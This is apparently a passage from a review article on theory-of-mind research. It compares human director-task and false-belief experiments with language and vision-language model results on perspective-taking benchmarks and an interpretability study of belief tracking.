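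### Neighbouring regions in the brain

Annese and colleagues also cite brain research to support their distinction between filtering and reasoning about hidden content. They say this distinction mirrors a division within the right temporo-parietal junction, a region towards the back of the right side of the brain, where an upper part handles theory of mind and a neighbouring lower part redirects attention.

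Brain imaging does link the region to both abilities. Saxe and Kanwisher reported in 2003 that it responds more strongly when people read about someone's false belief than about an outdated photograph. It also becomes active when people have to redirect their attention to something that appears in an unexpected place.

Researchers disagree about whether the same part of the region is involved in both redirecting attention and reasoning about beliefs. Mitchell found in 2008 that the area that responded to stories about beliefs also responded when people redirected their attention. Scholz and colleagues reported in 2009 that the two activities involved neighbouring but distinct areas. In 2016, Igelström and colleagues scanned people during five tasks involving social reasoning, attention or memory. They found separate areas for redirecting attention and attributing beliefs, which supports some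 kind of division. But the upper area they identified was active in all five tasks, so it doesn't match the description of an upper part devoted to theory of mind.

Evidence from brain damage suggests another division within theory of mind, between working out a perspective and managing more than one. *Other and Self Perspective Theory of Mind Neuroanatomically Dissociate during Acute Right Hemisphere Stroke*, a talk at the 2025 convention of the Association for Psychological Science, reported on 48 people who had recently had a stroke. Damage to the right temporo-parietal junction predicted how well they could implicitly infer another person's perspective, while damage to structures beneath the cortex predicted how well they could explicitly manage different perspectives.

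Even a clear division between attention and theory of mind wouldn't match the division between filtering and hidden-content reasoning. Redirecting attention means turning towards something unexpected, whereas filtering means not being drawn to an object that fits the request. Filtering may also involve thinking about the director, as it did for Rubio-Fernández's suspicious listeners, and a listener may search a hidden area without thinking about the director. To connect the brain regions to the household scenes, researchers would have to scan people working through those scenes or close equivalents.

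None of this can show how a language model works. The agent has no temporo-parietal junction, and its mistakes may resemble a human pattern for unrelated reasons. For example, an agent that took the nearest matching object would get most of the same scores without separate systems for attention and theory of mind. Two abilities that rely on different brain regions in people might share one mechanism in a language model, and two that rely on the same region might use separate mechanisms.

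More direct evidence would come from the model's internal activity. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot in Language Models* found that models hold a value, such as the colour of a cup, in the same kind of internal slot whether it describes reality or a character's belief, and that a separate mechanism selects between the two depending on the question. The study also distinguishes beliefs that the text states from beliefs that the model has to derive from what a character saw. Deriving a belief in this way is closer to what a listener in the director task must do.

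A similar study of filtering could check whether a model represents what the director sees, and whether changing that representation changes which object the model chooses. Outside researchers could not have done this with o3-mini, the model behind the household agent, because OpenAI never released its weights (the numbers that determine how the model processes text).

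## How people reason about things only their partner can see

People reason about things that only their partner can see, and they show signs of it before the age of two. But this evidence comes from experiments with easier problems than the one the household agent faced. Most measured how directors word their requests or what listeners infer from the wording. None placed a listener beside a plausible but wrong tie while only the director could see the right one.

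### Directors who allow for hidden objects

In the usual director task, the listener sees every object on the shelf, so only the director has to think about objects they cannot see. In *The division of labor in communication*, Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman tested whether directors allow for these hidden objects when they choose their words.

Their first experiment used data from 83 pairs of people, who played 24 rounds online. Each round showed a 3 × 3 grid of objects that differed in shape, colour and texture. The director typed a description of one object, the target, and the listener picked it out. In half the rounds, curtains hid two cells from the director. In half, the director could also see a second object with the same shape as the target.

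When the target was the only star directors could see, "the star" was enough to distinguish it from everything else in their view. They still used 1.25 more words on average when there were curtains, mostly to add the star's texture and sometimes its colour. In rounds without curtains, a second visible star added only 0.56 words.

The objects behind the curtains never had the same shape as the target, so "the star" would have been enough every time. Directors therefore could not have learned from listeners' mistakes that they needed the extra words. They seem to have added them as a precaution.

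A director could take this precaution without imagining any particular object, by following a rule such as "add detail whenever there is a curtain". Hawkins and colleagues consider such a rule for displays where almost anything could be hidden. Researchers could test for it by telling directors that the curtains hide only circles. A director who thinks about what is behind the curtains would go back to saying "the star", but one who follows the rule would still add detail.

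### What one adjective is worth

Suppose the director wants a blue square and sees no other square, but a curtain hides from her one object that the listener can see. If that object is equally likely to be any combination of four shapes and four colours, there is a 1 in 4 chance that it fits "the square" but only a 1 in 16 chance that it fits "the blue square". A listener who forgets about the curtain and sees two objects that fit the description will pick the wrong one half the time, so mentioning the colour makes a mistake less likely.

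| How often the listener forgets the director's view | Errors after "the square" | Errors after "the blue square" |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Half the time | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

The adjective prevents three-quarters of the errors, but a listener who never forgets doesn't need it. How careful a director should be therefore depends on how careful she expects the listener to be.

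Hawkins and colleagues turn this into a model of how two partners share the effort. A director who fully considers the curtains gives each possible description *u* the value

*U*(*u*) = Σₕ *P*(*h*) log *L*(*o* | *u*, *C* + *h*) − cost(*u*).

Here *o* is the target, *C* is the set of objects the director can see, and *h* is an object that might be behind the curtain, with probability *P*(*h*). *L* is the chance that the listener picks the target when *h* is there too. The director averages over everything that might be hidden and subtracts the effort of a longer description.

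A director who ignores the curtains leaves *h* out. Real directors may fall in between, so the model gives each director a weight *w* from 0, for ignoring the listener's view, to 1, for fully considering it. Listeners have a similar weight for the director's view. Considering the other person's view takes effort, so each partner chooses the *w* that maximises

expected accuracy − *βw*,

where *β* is the cost of that effort. Expected accuracy depends on the weight each partner expects the other to use. A listener who expects detailed descriptions can afford to pay less attention to the curtains, and one with a careless director has to pay more.

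In one simulation with *β* = 0.1, the best weight was 0.33 for the director and 0.55 for the listener. The simulated director switched from "the square" to "the blue square" at a weight of 0.235, and to "the blue checked square" at 0.325. The director's best weight is thus just high enough to produce the most detailed description, and a higher weight would take more effort without changing what the director says.

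In the first experiment, the weight that best fitted the directors' descriptions was close to 1, which means they considered the curtains fully instead of making this kind of compromise. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for effort to matter. That may be right, but they did not measure effort separately, and the model can fit either result by assuming a different amount of effort.

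### Directors with and without a script

The model would explain why vague scripted requests led to errors in the 2003 experiments by Keysar, Lin and Barr. Hawkins and colleagues repeated the task online with 116 pairs. At the critical moments, some directors had to send the original wording, while others chose their own. In one arrangement, the scripted request was for "the tape" when both partners could see a cassette tape but only the listener could see a roll of sticky tape.

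Listeners tried to move the hidden object in 51% of critical trials when directors followed a script, but in only 20% when directors wrote their own phrases, such as "the clear audio cassette tape". Independent judges found that the scripted phrases fitted the hidden object at least as well as the target, while the directors' own phrases fitted the target much better. The better a phrase fitted the target compared with the hidden object, the fewer errors listeners made (a correlation of −0.81).

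Listeners in the unscripted games may not have thought any harder about the director's view, since a precise description identifies the right object even for someone who ignores the curtains. But directors could not always guess which detail would help. Many of the remaining errors came from a pair of brushes so similar that almost no extra detail would have told them apart.

Errors also became less common with practice, falling from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth across both kinds of game. Hawkins and colleagues interpret this as adaptation, in which listeners notice that the director is making less effort than expected and make more themselves. More simply, listeners could have learned to avoid the curtained cells, because after each mistake the game returned the object to its place and told both players. Giving listeners a new director halfway through would help to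 separate these explanations, since some of the errors should return if listeners had adapted to one person's habits.

People rarely make these errors when the display is simple. In a supplementary experiment, 72 people played with a program that gave vague requests, such as "the square" when the listener could also see a square hidden from the director. They chose wrongly in 4.9% of these trials, compared with 8.4% of trials that had no such competitor. The household scene Perspective Taking has only two candidates, so people would probably do very well on it too.

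The household director also resembles the scripted directors more than the unscripted ones. If it had given the colour of the tie it wanted in Distractor, the listener's red tie would no longer have fitted the request, and the scene would have been much like Hidden. The agent's errors in Distractor therefore depend partly on a vagueness that people tend to avoid when they know their partner can see more than they do.

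### Working out what a speaker cannot see

Listeners can also infer what a speaker sees from the speaker's words. In *A new Director task*, Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger asked 40 people how likely it was that the speaker knew about the object in the grey cell, the same question that had made listeners suspicious in the orange fish experiment. Their later study, which supplied the colour-word rates used earlier, tested how precise such judgements are.

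In their first experiment, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez showed 60 people pairs of 2 × 2 grids with a coloured shape in each corner. Above each grid was a speaker's description of one shape. Participants knew that the speaker had a blind spot in the same corner of both grids, but not which corner. For each pair, they had to work out which shapes the speaker meant and where the blind spot was. They answered by moving a marker around a square, placing it closer to a corner the surer they were.

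The researchers compared these answers with a model that considers the target *t* and the speaker's knowledge *b* together. After hearing the words *u*, it calculates

*p*(*t*, *b* | *u*) ∝ Σᵣ *p*(*u* | *t*, *b*, *r*) *p*(*r*) *p*(*t* | *b*) *p*(*b*),

where *r* is the speaker's tendency to add unnecessary adjectives. Like the second strategy in the model by Seghi and colleagues, this one works backwards from the speaker's words, but it also allows for the fact that some speakers are wordier than others.

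For example, suppose the first grid has a blue star at the top left, a red star at the bottom right, and two other shapes, and the speaker asks for "the star". A speaker who sees both stars would rarely leave out the colour, so one star is probably in the blind spot. In the second grid, the speaker asks for "the square", and the only square is at the bottom right. The speaker must be able to see that corner, so the blind spot is probably at the top left and "the star" probably meant the red one.

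The table gives the probabilities for a speaker who leaves out the colour 5.5% of the time when the listener needs it and 45% of the time otherwise. The last column is for a simpler model, which infers what the speaker must be able to see but does not use the speaker's wording.

| Possible blind spot | At the start | After "the star" | After "the square" | Simpler model, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
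| Top left (blue star) | 25% | 40% | 67% | 20% |
| Bottom right (red star) | 25% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Each of the other corners | 25% | 10% | 16% | 40% |

The simpler model rules out the bottom right corner but then favours the wrong corners. This is because it treats "the star" as equally natural whether the speaker sees one star or two, and a speaker who sees two has more stars to ask for.

People's average judgements about the blind spot correlated at 0.95 with the full model and 0.56 with the simpler one. Individual answers were noisier, with average correlations of 0.59 and 0.35. But both models predicted equally well which shapes people thought the speaker meant, with a correlation of 0.99. Most descriptions fitted only one shape, so a listener could choose correctly without considering what the speaker knew. As with the orange fish, the difference appeared only in answers to a question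 about the speaker's view.

A second experiment tested whether people adjust to a speaker's habits. The 122 people analysed first read three requests containing between zero and three unnecessary size words in total. The speaker then asked for "the small triangle". If the speaker had been concise, people took "small" as a sign that the speaker could also see a larger triangle, and used this to locate the blind spot. If every earlier request had contained an unnecessary size word, they could not tell where it was. In a third experiment, with 200 people and pictures of everyday objects, the full model again correlated at 0.95 with judgements of what the speaker knew.

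These are fine-grained inferences about another person's view, but the participants had a lot of help. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez told them there was something the speaker couldn't see, asked them about it directly, and gave them as much time as they wanted. The participants could also see every object themselves and had to work out which ones the speaker didn't know about, whereas the listener in Distractor has to consider a tie it has never seen.

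### Going to look

The closest human evidence on searching a place that only a partner can see comes from infants. In *12- and 18-month-old infants follow gaze to spaces behind barriers*, Moll and Tomasello (2004) tested 39 infants with four barriers, such as a dividing wall and an open drawer. An experimenter looked behind each barrier and said "Oh!" with an excited expression. The infant had to crawl or walk over to see what she saw. In the control trials, she looked in the same way at a toy on the wall.

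The 18-month-olds looked behind an average of 3.26 of the four barriers when the experimenter had looked behind them, and 0.26 when she had looked at the wall. The 12-month-olds averaged 0.90 and 0.10. In the control trials of a second study, the experimenter looked at a sticker on the front of the barrier, which drew attention to the barrier. The 18-month-olds looked behind an average of 2.83 barriers when she had looked behind them, and 1.00 in the control trials.

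Moll and Tomasello interpret this as possible evidence of Level 1 perspective-taking, because the infants seemed to know that the adult could see something the infants could not. They also suggest that the opposite case, in which the child sees something the adult can't, may be harder because the visible object is hard to ignore. Annese and colleagues, by contrast, treat ignoring what a partner cannot see as the simpler step.

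Moll and Tomasello acknowledge that infants might follow an adult's gaze automatically, without understanding that the adult sees anything. The review *Do the Eyes Have It?* includes some evidence against this. In a study by Okumura and colleagues, 12-month-olds followed the gaze of both a person and a robot, but expected to find an object only where the person had looked. If the infants had merely been turning in the same direction, the person's gaze and the robot's should have had the same effect.

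Even so, the infants had an easier problem than the agent did in Distractor. The experimenter's gaze showed them where to look, and they had no similar toy in front of them to mistake for the one she saw. The agent had only a verbal request, and a tie within its reach seemed to fit that request.

### The missing human control

Annese and colleagues compared their agent with published results on adults but did not test any people in the household. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) compares people and models in the same game. The director and the listener see the same 12 baskets, and the listener also sees some extra ones. The game therefore tests whether the listener can ignore objects the director can't see, but it includes no objects that only the director can see.

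A fair control would match the agent's task as closely as possible, giving people the same descriptions, instructions, requests, actions and 15-step limit. Human directors shouldn't choose their own words, because they might add the detail that removes the problem. The main measure would again be the first object taken, along with the number of steps and questions.

Each person should play only one scene, because someone who had been fooled in Distractor would be on guard in Not That, whereas the agent starts every run with no memory of earlier ones. With 100 people per scene, the margin of error would be at most about 10 percentage points.

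The scenes also need to separate the difficulty of imagining an unseen tie from the temptation of a nearby wrong one. Four arrangements would do this, and the agent would have to play them too:

| | Right tie in view, one location away | Right tie where only the director can see it |
|---|---|---|
| No other tie | The listener walks over and takes it | Hidden |
| A tie that only the listener can see, within reach | The listener has to pass over the near tie | Distractor |

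If imagining unseen objects is the main difficulty, both scenes on the right should produce more errors than those on the left. If the nearby tie is the problem, the errors should be in the bottom row. Errors only in Distractor would mean listeners can reject a convenient tie when they see a better one, but not when they have to suppose one exists.

Researchers who compare prompts with and without a mention of unseen places should also test people, who may know without being told that a home usually contains more than they can see from one spot. If the mention helped the agent much more than it helped people, the agent's original errors would come more from what it had been told than from an inability to reason about the director.

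*Not That* would also need a human baseline. A listener in its task has good reason to take the tie that both partners can see, and many people might do so. If most did, the agent's score of zero out of five would match ordinary human behaviour, even though it differs from the planner's solution.

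## Tests with written stories: knowing who saw what and inferring what they believe

The household agent may have misjudged the director's view, or judged it correctly and then not used it. Written stories make these two failures easier to tell apart, because researchers can ask a model who saw each event and then ask what a character believes. Models tested in 2024 were much better at the first question than the second. But the second question mostly required them to ignore information the character didn't have, so these results don't show that models filter well and struggle only to reason about what they can't see themselves.

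### Who saw the boots move?

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested eight language models on two sets of material. The first came from ToMi, a collection of short stories modelled on Sally and Anne. This is one of them, slightly shortened:

| Event | Who perceives it |
|---|---|
| Ella enters the cellar | Ella |
| Lucas enters the cellar | Ella and Lucas |
| The boots are in a cupboard in the cellar | Ella and Lucas |
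| Lucas leaves the cellar | Ella and Lucas |
| Ella moves the boots to the pantry | Ella |

Lucas will look for the boots in the cupboard. The researchers asked each model to list which characters perceived the event in each sentence. In a separate test, the models answered the belief question from the story alone. The researchers asked the belief question again with the correct list of perceivers attached. For five of the models, they also deleted every sentence describing something the character hadn't perceived and asked the belief question about what was left. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for stories in which someone has a false belief.

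| Model | Who perceived each sentence | Belief, plain story | Belief, perceivers listed | Belief, unseen sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.5 | 23.7 | 43.2 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0 | 78.0 | 72.3 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 99.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8 | 29.0 | 72.4 | Not tested |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6 | 27.7 | 38.4 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 73.3 | 12.7 | 10.4 | Not tested |
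| Llama-3 70B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 98.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.7 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 97.0 |

Telling the models who perceived what raised their average accuracy on the belief question only from 50% to 52%, even though it should have made the question much easier. Four models improved and four got worse, with Llama-3's accuracy falling by 48 percentage points. Jung and colleagues conclude that models are good at inferring what people perceive but have trouble inferring beliefs from those perceptions.

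The gap looks even larger in the second set of material, FANToM, where people leave and rejoin conversations. When someone had missed part of the conversation, the models identified who heard each remark 81–98% of the time, but none scored above 2% on beliefs. When the models were told who had heard each remark, the best score on beliefs was 4.5%.

The two FANToM scores use very different standards, however. The perception score gives credit for each remark, while the other requires correct answers to five types of question about the same piece of information. A model that got each type right half the time, independently of the others, would score only 3%. The perception score would also be lower if it required a model to get every remark in a conversation right. These conversations average about 23 remarks, so a model with 97% accuracy per remark would get a whole conversation right only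 about half the time (0.97²³ ≈ 0.50), if its errors were independent.

ToMi has a milder version of this problem. Only one sentence in the story about the boots determines where Lucas will look, and a model can miss it and still score well on the rest.

Jung and colleagues also checked whether the models that were better at identifying who perceived what were better at inferring beliefs. The correlation was near zero for ToMi's true-belief stories, in which everyone sees everything that happens in the room. Elsewhere it was moderate but not statistically significant. Belief scores with and without the list of perceivers were positively correlated (above 0.6 in FANToM), which is unsurprising because the questions were the same.

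With eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant by the usual test. The FANToM correlations, calculated from the published scores, are about 0.68 for true beliefs and 0.64 for false ones, so they also fall short. The changes within each model when the researchers deleted sentences are much stronger evidence than these comparisons between models.

### Cutting the story down to what a character knows

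SimToM, a method that Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Think Twice*, removes the parts of a story that describe events the character doesn't know about. It uses two prompts. The first gives the model the story and asks which events the character knows about. The second gives it only those events and asks the original question.

For Lucas, the first step removes the sentence about Ella moving the boots. In the shortened story, the boots are in the cupboard and there is no mention of the pantry. "Where will Lucas look for the boots?" now has the same answer as "Where are the boots?", so a model can answer it without distinguishing Lucas's belief from reality. Only deciding what to delete requires taking his perspective, and that step is attentional filtering applied to sentences instead of objects on a shelf.

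SimToM raised GPT-4's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 25.5% to 87.75%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 67.25% to 81%. When Wilf and colleagues combined the filtering and answering steps in one prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 58.75%, lower than without SimToM. It often answered with the true state of the world instead of the character's belief. When people filtered the story for it, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 96%.

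Jung and colleagues got similar results when they supplied the correct perceivers and used a program to delete what the character had not perceived. All five models then scored at least 97% on ToMi's false-belief stories. In both studies, models did best when the information the character lacked was removed from the story. Jung and colleagues describe the underlying problem as weak inhibitory control, meaning difficulty suppressing irrelevant information.

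In Jung and colleagues' comparison, however, SimToM halved GPT-4o's score on false beliefs, to 45%, compared with the plain stories. On true-belief stories, four of the five models scored lower with deleted sentences than with a list of the perceivers. GPT-4o, for example, scored 66% rather than 85%.

The wording of the question may cause some of the errors, because asking where someone will look may lead a model to answer as if that person's belief were false. An earlier program called SymbolicToM also gives the model only what a character knows, but it changes "Where will Bob look for the celery?" to "Where is the celery?" GPT-4o then answered every true-belief question correctly.

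### How this differs from the household split

In the story tests, the easier first step is saying who perceived what, and the harder second step is answering without the information the character missed. In the household study, Annese and colleagues treat that second step as the easy one, because their agent supposedly filters without error. An agent with the weakness that Jung and colleagues found would know that the director can't see a tie but take it anyway, which could explain the errors in Distractor.

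The boots story doesn't require reasoning about hidden content, because it gives the boots' old and new locations. In Distractor, the agent has to consider a tie that no description mentions, so deleting sentences can't supply it.

Wilf and colleagues acknowledge that taking a perspective in real situations may involve inferring information as well as hiding it. They tried SimToM on 30 questions about everyday texts, such as a blog post about a love interest who hadn't replied to a message. GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested that the person might have been busy with schoolwork, which the post hinted at and which was the key to the answer. In other cases it made up a premise that had no basis in the text. An agent reasoning about a hidden compartment needs to infer what the evidence supports without inventing premises.

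### When the question doesn't mention knowledge

Models may also fail to filter out what a character doesn't know because nothing indicates that the character's knowledge matters. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 stories that average 93 words. In one, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog. Deeper in the brush, the dog stops beside a badly injured person. Mark calls the dog. The question is whether he will next look for the dog or call an ambulance.

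Mark doesn't know about the injured person, so he should look for the dog. Each story has two options, so guessing would score 50% on average. GPT-5.4 scored 61% and Claude 4.5 Opus, the best model, scored 69%. Two people who each answered 50 questions averaged 92%.

An instruction to pay attention to what the characters know raised the models' accuracy by 14.8 points on average, and the best model reached 85%, so some of the original errors came from not applying an ability the models had. The models may also have treated the question as a request to continue the story. When writers mention an injured stranger, the stranger usually matters later in the plot, so a model that was predicting the plot would choose the ambulance. Asking what Mark knows before asking what he will do would show whether a model had made this mistake.

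The prompt in *PerspAct* included a similar reminder about the director, but the household agent still usually took the wrong tie in Distractor.

### Reasoning models and the old-place rule

More recent models make almost no errors on standard false-belief stories. In January 2026, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn reported in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude answered every question correctly in several versions of the Sally and Anne story, including questions about what one character thought another believed. Grok-3-mini's only error was on a question of this last kind.

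De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories with small changes that alter the right answer. Across seven of these, Claude earned 71% of the available points when it reasoned first and 50% when it didn't. Models sometimes worked out what each character knew in their written reasoning without being asked to, much as SimToM requires. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, and probably doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

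Almost every model failed two of the altered stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves the room. While he is out, Lin moves the flower to an aquarium. In the other, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he can see where the flower is, so the expected answers are the aquarium and the suitcase. GPT-5 scored half the points on the first story, and all other scores on the two stories were zero. In its reasoning on the second story, Claude called it "a classic false belief task".

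De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail here because they can't picture the scene. But the expected answers are also debatable. Readers are told that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, but not whether the question is about the moment he comes in or a few seconds later, after he has looked around. The researchers didn't test people on these stories.

The simple rule that someone who has been away will look in the old place would explain both the failures and the near-perfect scores on standard stories. The rule gives the right answer whenever the character missed the move and can't see its result. True-belief stories can show whether a model relies on it, because a character who has been away but saw the object move will look in the new place.

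De Haan and colleagues reprint an earlier study's results for o3-mini, the model behind the household agent, on a reworded version of ToMi. That study varied how much the model reasoned before it answered.

| Reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini's score on false beliefs rose from mediocre to 99.5%, but its score on true beliefs fell by about as much. This would happen if it increasingly answered with the object's old location, whatever the character had seen, so the high score isn't good evidence that it tracks beliefs. Other reasoning models showed a similar imbalance. For example, o1-preview scored 100% on false beliefs and 36% on true ones.

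### Open models and a broader benchmark

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, avoided this problem by using matched stories. In one, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he is there. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the two possible next words:

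log *P*(garage) − log *P*(fridge).

The result should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it. A model that always favours the garage gets only half the stories right.

In February 2026, Trott and colleagues reported results for 41 models whose weights are public. Only 14 of them (34%) gave significantly different probabilities depending on whether the character had seen the move. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. But the sample left out the strongest commercial models, and the test measured each model's next-word predictions without letting it reason first.

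The study also found that models were more likely to choose the old place after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". People showed the same tendency, with an effect near the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" signals a false belief, since people tend to say "knows" when a belief is true. A model can learn that association from text without working out what David saw.

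Leading models do much better on CoMMET, a set of 591 illustrated stories that Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) presented in *CoMMET*, first released in March 2026. It covers desires, emotions, intentions and moral judgement as well as beliefs. Models write their own answers, and a story counts as correct only if every answer about it is right. These are some of the results for stories that models could answer from the text alone:

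| | All stories | Belief | Belief and desire together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.1% | 84.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 96.2% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.2% | 98.1% | 57.1% |

These results do not show that the models understand minds better than people do. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the human errors to overthinking or missing details, and a person who gets even one of a story's questions wrong gets no credit for that story.

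One story, from the psychological test on which CoMMET is based, resembles the director task. Marie asks her father to pack "the big cookie". The kitchen has three cookies, but he can see only the small and medium ones, so he will pack the medium one. Most models, including GPT-5.4, chose the largest. When the researchers told them that he had packed the medium one and asked why, their explanation was that the largest might be too big for a snack.

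This is a failure of filtering, since nothing in the story is hidden from the model. Only a picture shows what the father can see, so the models may have misread the picture rather than failed to consider his view. But their explanations didn't mention his view even after they learned which cookie he had packed.

### What someone learns by looking into a transparent container

Models may fail on the stories about transparent containers because they don't represent beliefs or because they lack common sense about seeing. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi et al. (2024) tried to identify the step models miss by adding it to the story.

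In one of the 14 scenarios, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The expected answer is ice cream, because she can see it through the container. The table shows how often GPT-4 answered correctly across all the scenarios.

| Change to the story | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
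| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" didn't help, so misunderstanding the word was probably not the problem. Saying that she looked at the container helped somewhat, but saying that she recognised the contents produced a large improvement. The last two rows are controls, which show that a longer story or a mention of her mental state accounts for only part of that large improvement.

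Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, take this as evidence that many such errors come from limited knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. That may be right, but the successful change also supplies most of the answer. If Anna recognises the ice cream, she knows what it is, so the model no longer has to work out what she believes. The result shows that GPT-4 could use a stated fact about someone's knowledge, but not that it could have represented the belief without that statement.

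The two explanations also overlap. Pi and colleagues argue that inferring knowledge from sight is a crucial part of theory of mind. The models in Jung and colleagues' study had trouble with this same inference when they correctly identified who had perceived each event but still gave the wrong belief. The expected answer may also be less obvious than it seems, since Pi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people, too, did relatively badly on transparent-container stories.

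### How a model keeps track of who believes what

Looking inside a model can help show whether it uses a general method or relies on familiar wording. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one of the models Jung and colleagues tested.

They used simple stories with two characters. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Both containers are opaque. The model represents each word of the text as a list of numbers, which it updates through a series of layers, and later words can draw on information stored at earlier ones. Prakash and colleagues found that it reaches the answer in these steps:

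1. It marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup together with the mark for the coffee.
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the end of the text, where it will produce the answer.
4. It uses these copies to find the place where the same two marks are stored, and retrieves the mark for the drink, "second".
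5. It uses "second" to find the drink with that mark, and retrieves the word "coffee".

The researchers call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks. To test them, they copied the model's internal state at the end of a second story into the same position in the original story. In the second story, Carla came first and her cup held tea.

When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the state contained the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The state must have contained the mark "first", which led the model to the first drink in the original story. This is strong evidence for the two-step lookup, because a model that had copied the drink directly would have answered "tea" in both layer ranges.

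If the story says that Carla can see what Bob does, the model also creates a mark that links the two characters. It uses this mark to retrieve information about Bob and add it to what Carla knows. SimToM instead starts with everything in the story and removes what the character missed.

The model's method is systematic, but Prakash and colleagues studied it only in stories where the model answered correctly. They also told the model to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something, and the stories stated outright who could see whom. The same Llama model scored only 32% on false beliefs when Jung and colleagues gave it the correct list of perceivers. A model with a mechanism for tracking beliefs in simple stories evidently won't always use it successfully in others.

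The lookbacks also work only if the text has mentioned the thing to be retrieved. In Distractor, the model has no stored mark for the tie the director wants. It would first have to suppose that this tie exists, which Prakash and colleagues' stories never require.

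## Director tasks with images: where filtering itself fails

Leaving out what a director cannot see seems to be harder for models than the household agent's perfect filtering score suggests. When a similar task is shown in pictures, vision-language models often report correctly which objects the director can see and then choose the one the director can't. Models also make this kind of mistake when the scene is written out as text, so misreading the image is only part of the problem.

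### Three questions about one table

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed nine models pictures of coloured blocks on a table. One scene has a small, a medium and a large block. A director stands on the far side, and a partition hides the large block from the director but not from the model. The director says, "move the largest block to the right". The model should move the medium block, which is the largest one the director can see. Moving the large block is an egocentric error.

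The models answered three separate prompts about each of 12 scenes:

- **Prompt A** asks which blocks the director can see.
- **Prompt B** gives the director's request and asks which block to move.
- **Prompt C** asks both questions, starting with what the director can see.

The team ran every prompt three times and counted the majority answer. The table shows the number of scenes out of 12.

| Model | A: view correct | B: move correct | B: hidden block chosen | C: view correct | C: move correct |
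|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| All models | 71.3% | 12.0% | 77.8% | 63.9% | 59.3% |

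The 12.0% for prompt B comes almost entirely from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The other eight models made one correct move out of 96 between them. Picking one of the three blocks at random would have been right about a third of the time, so these models were consistently following the wrong rule.

The contrast between prompts A and B is clearest for Claude Opus 4.7, which described the director's view correctly in 11 scenes but moved the right block in only one. The contrast is much weaker for Kimi K2.6, which got five scenes right on prompt A. Exactly one of the three blocks is hidden, so guessing which one would give four correct scenes on average. Kimi may therefore not have identified what the director could see.

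### What the controls exclude

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the errors occurred because the models couldn't tell which block was largest or didn't understand the request. They removed the partition in one version and moved the director to the model's side of the table in another. The director could now see everything, so the model could answer correctly from its own view. They ran these controls on seven models, leaving out Kimi and Qwen because they were slow. All seven chose the right block in at least 11 of 12 scenes in both versions.

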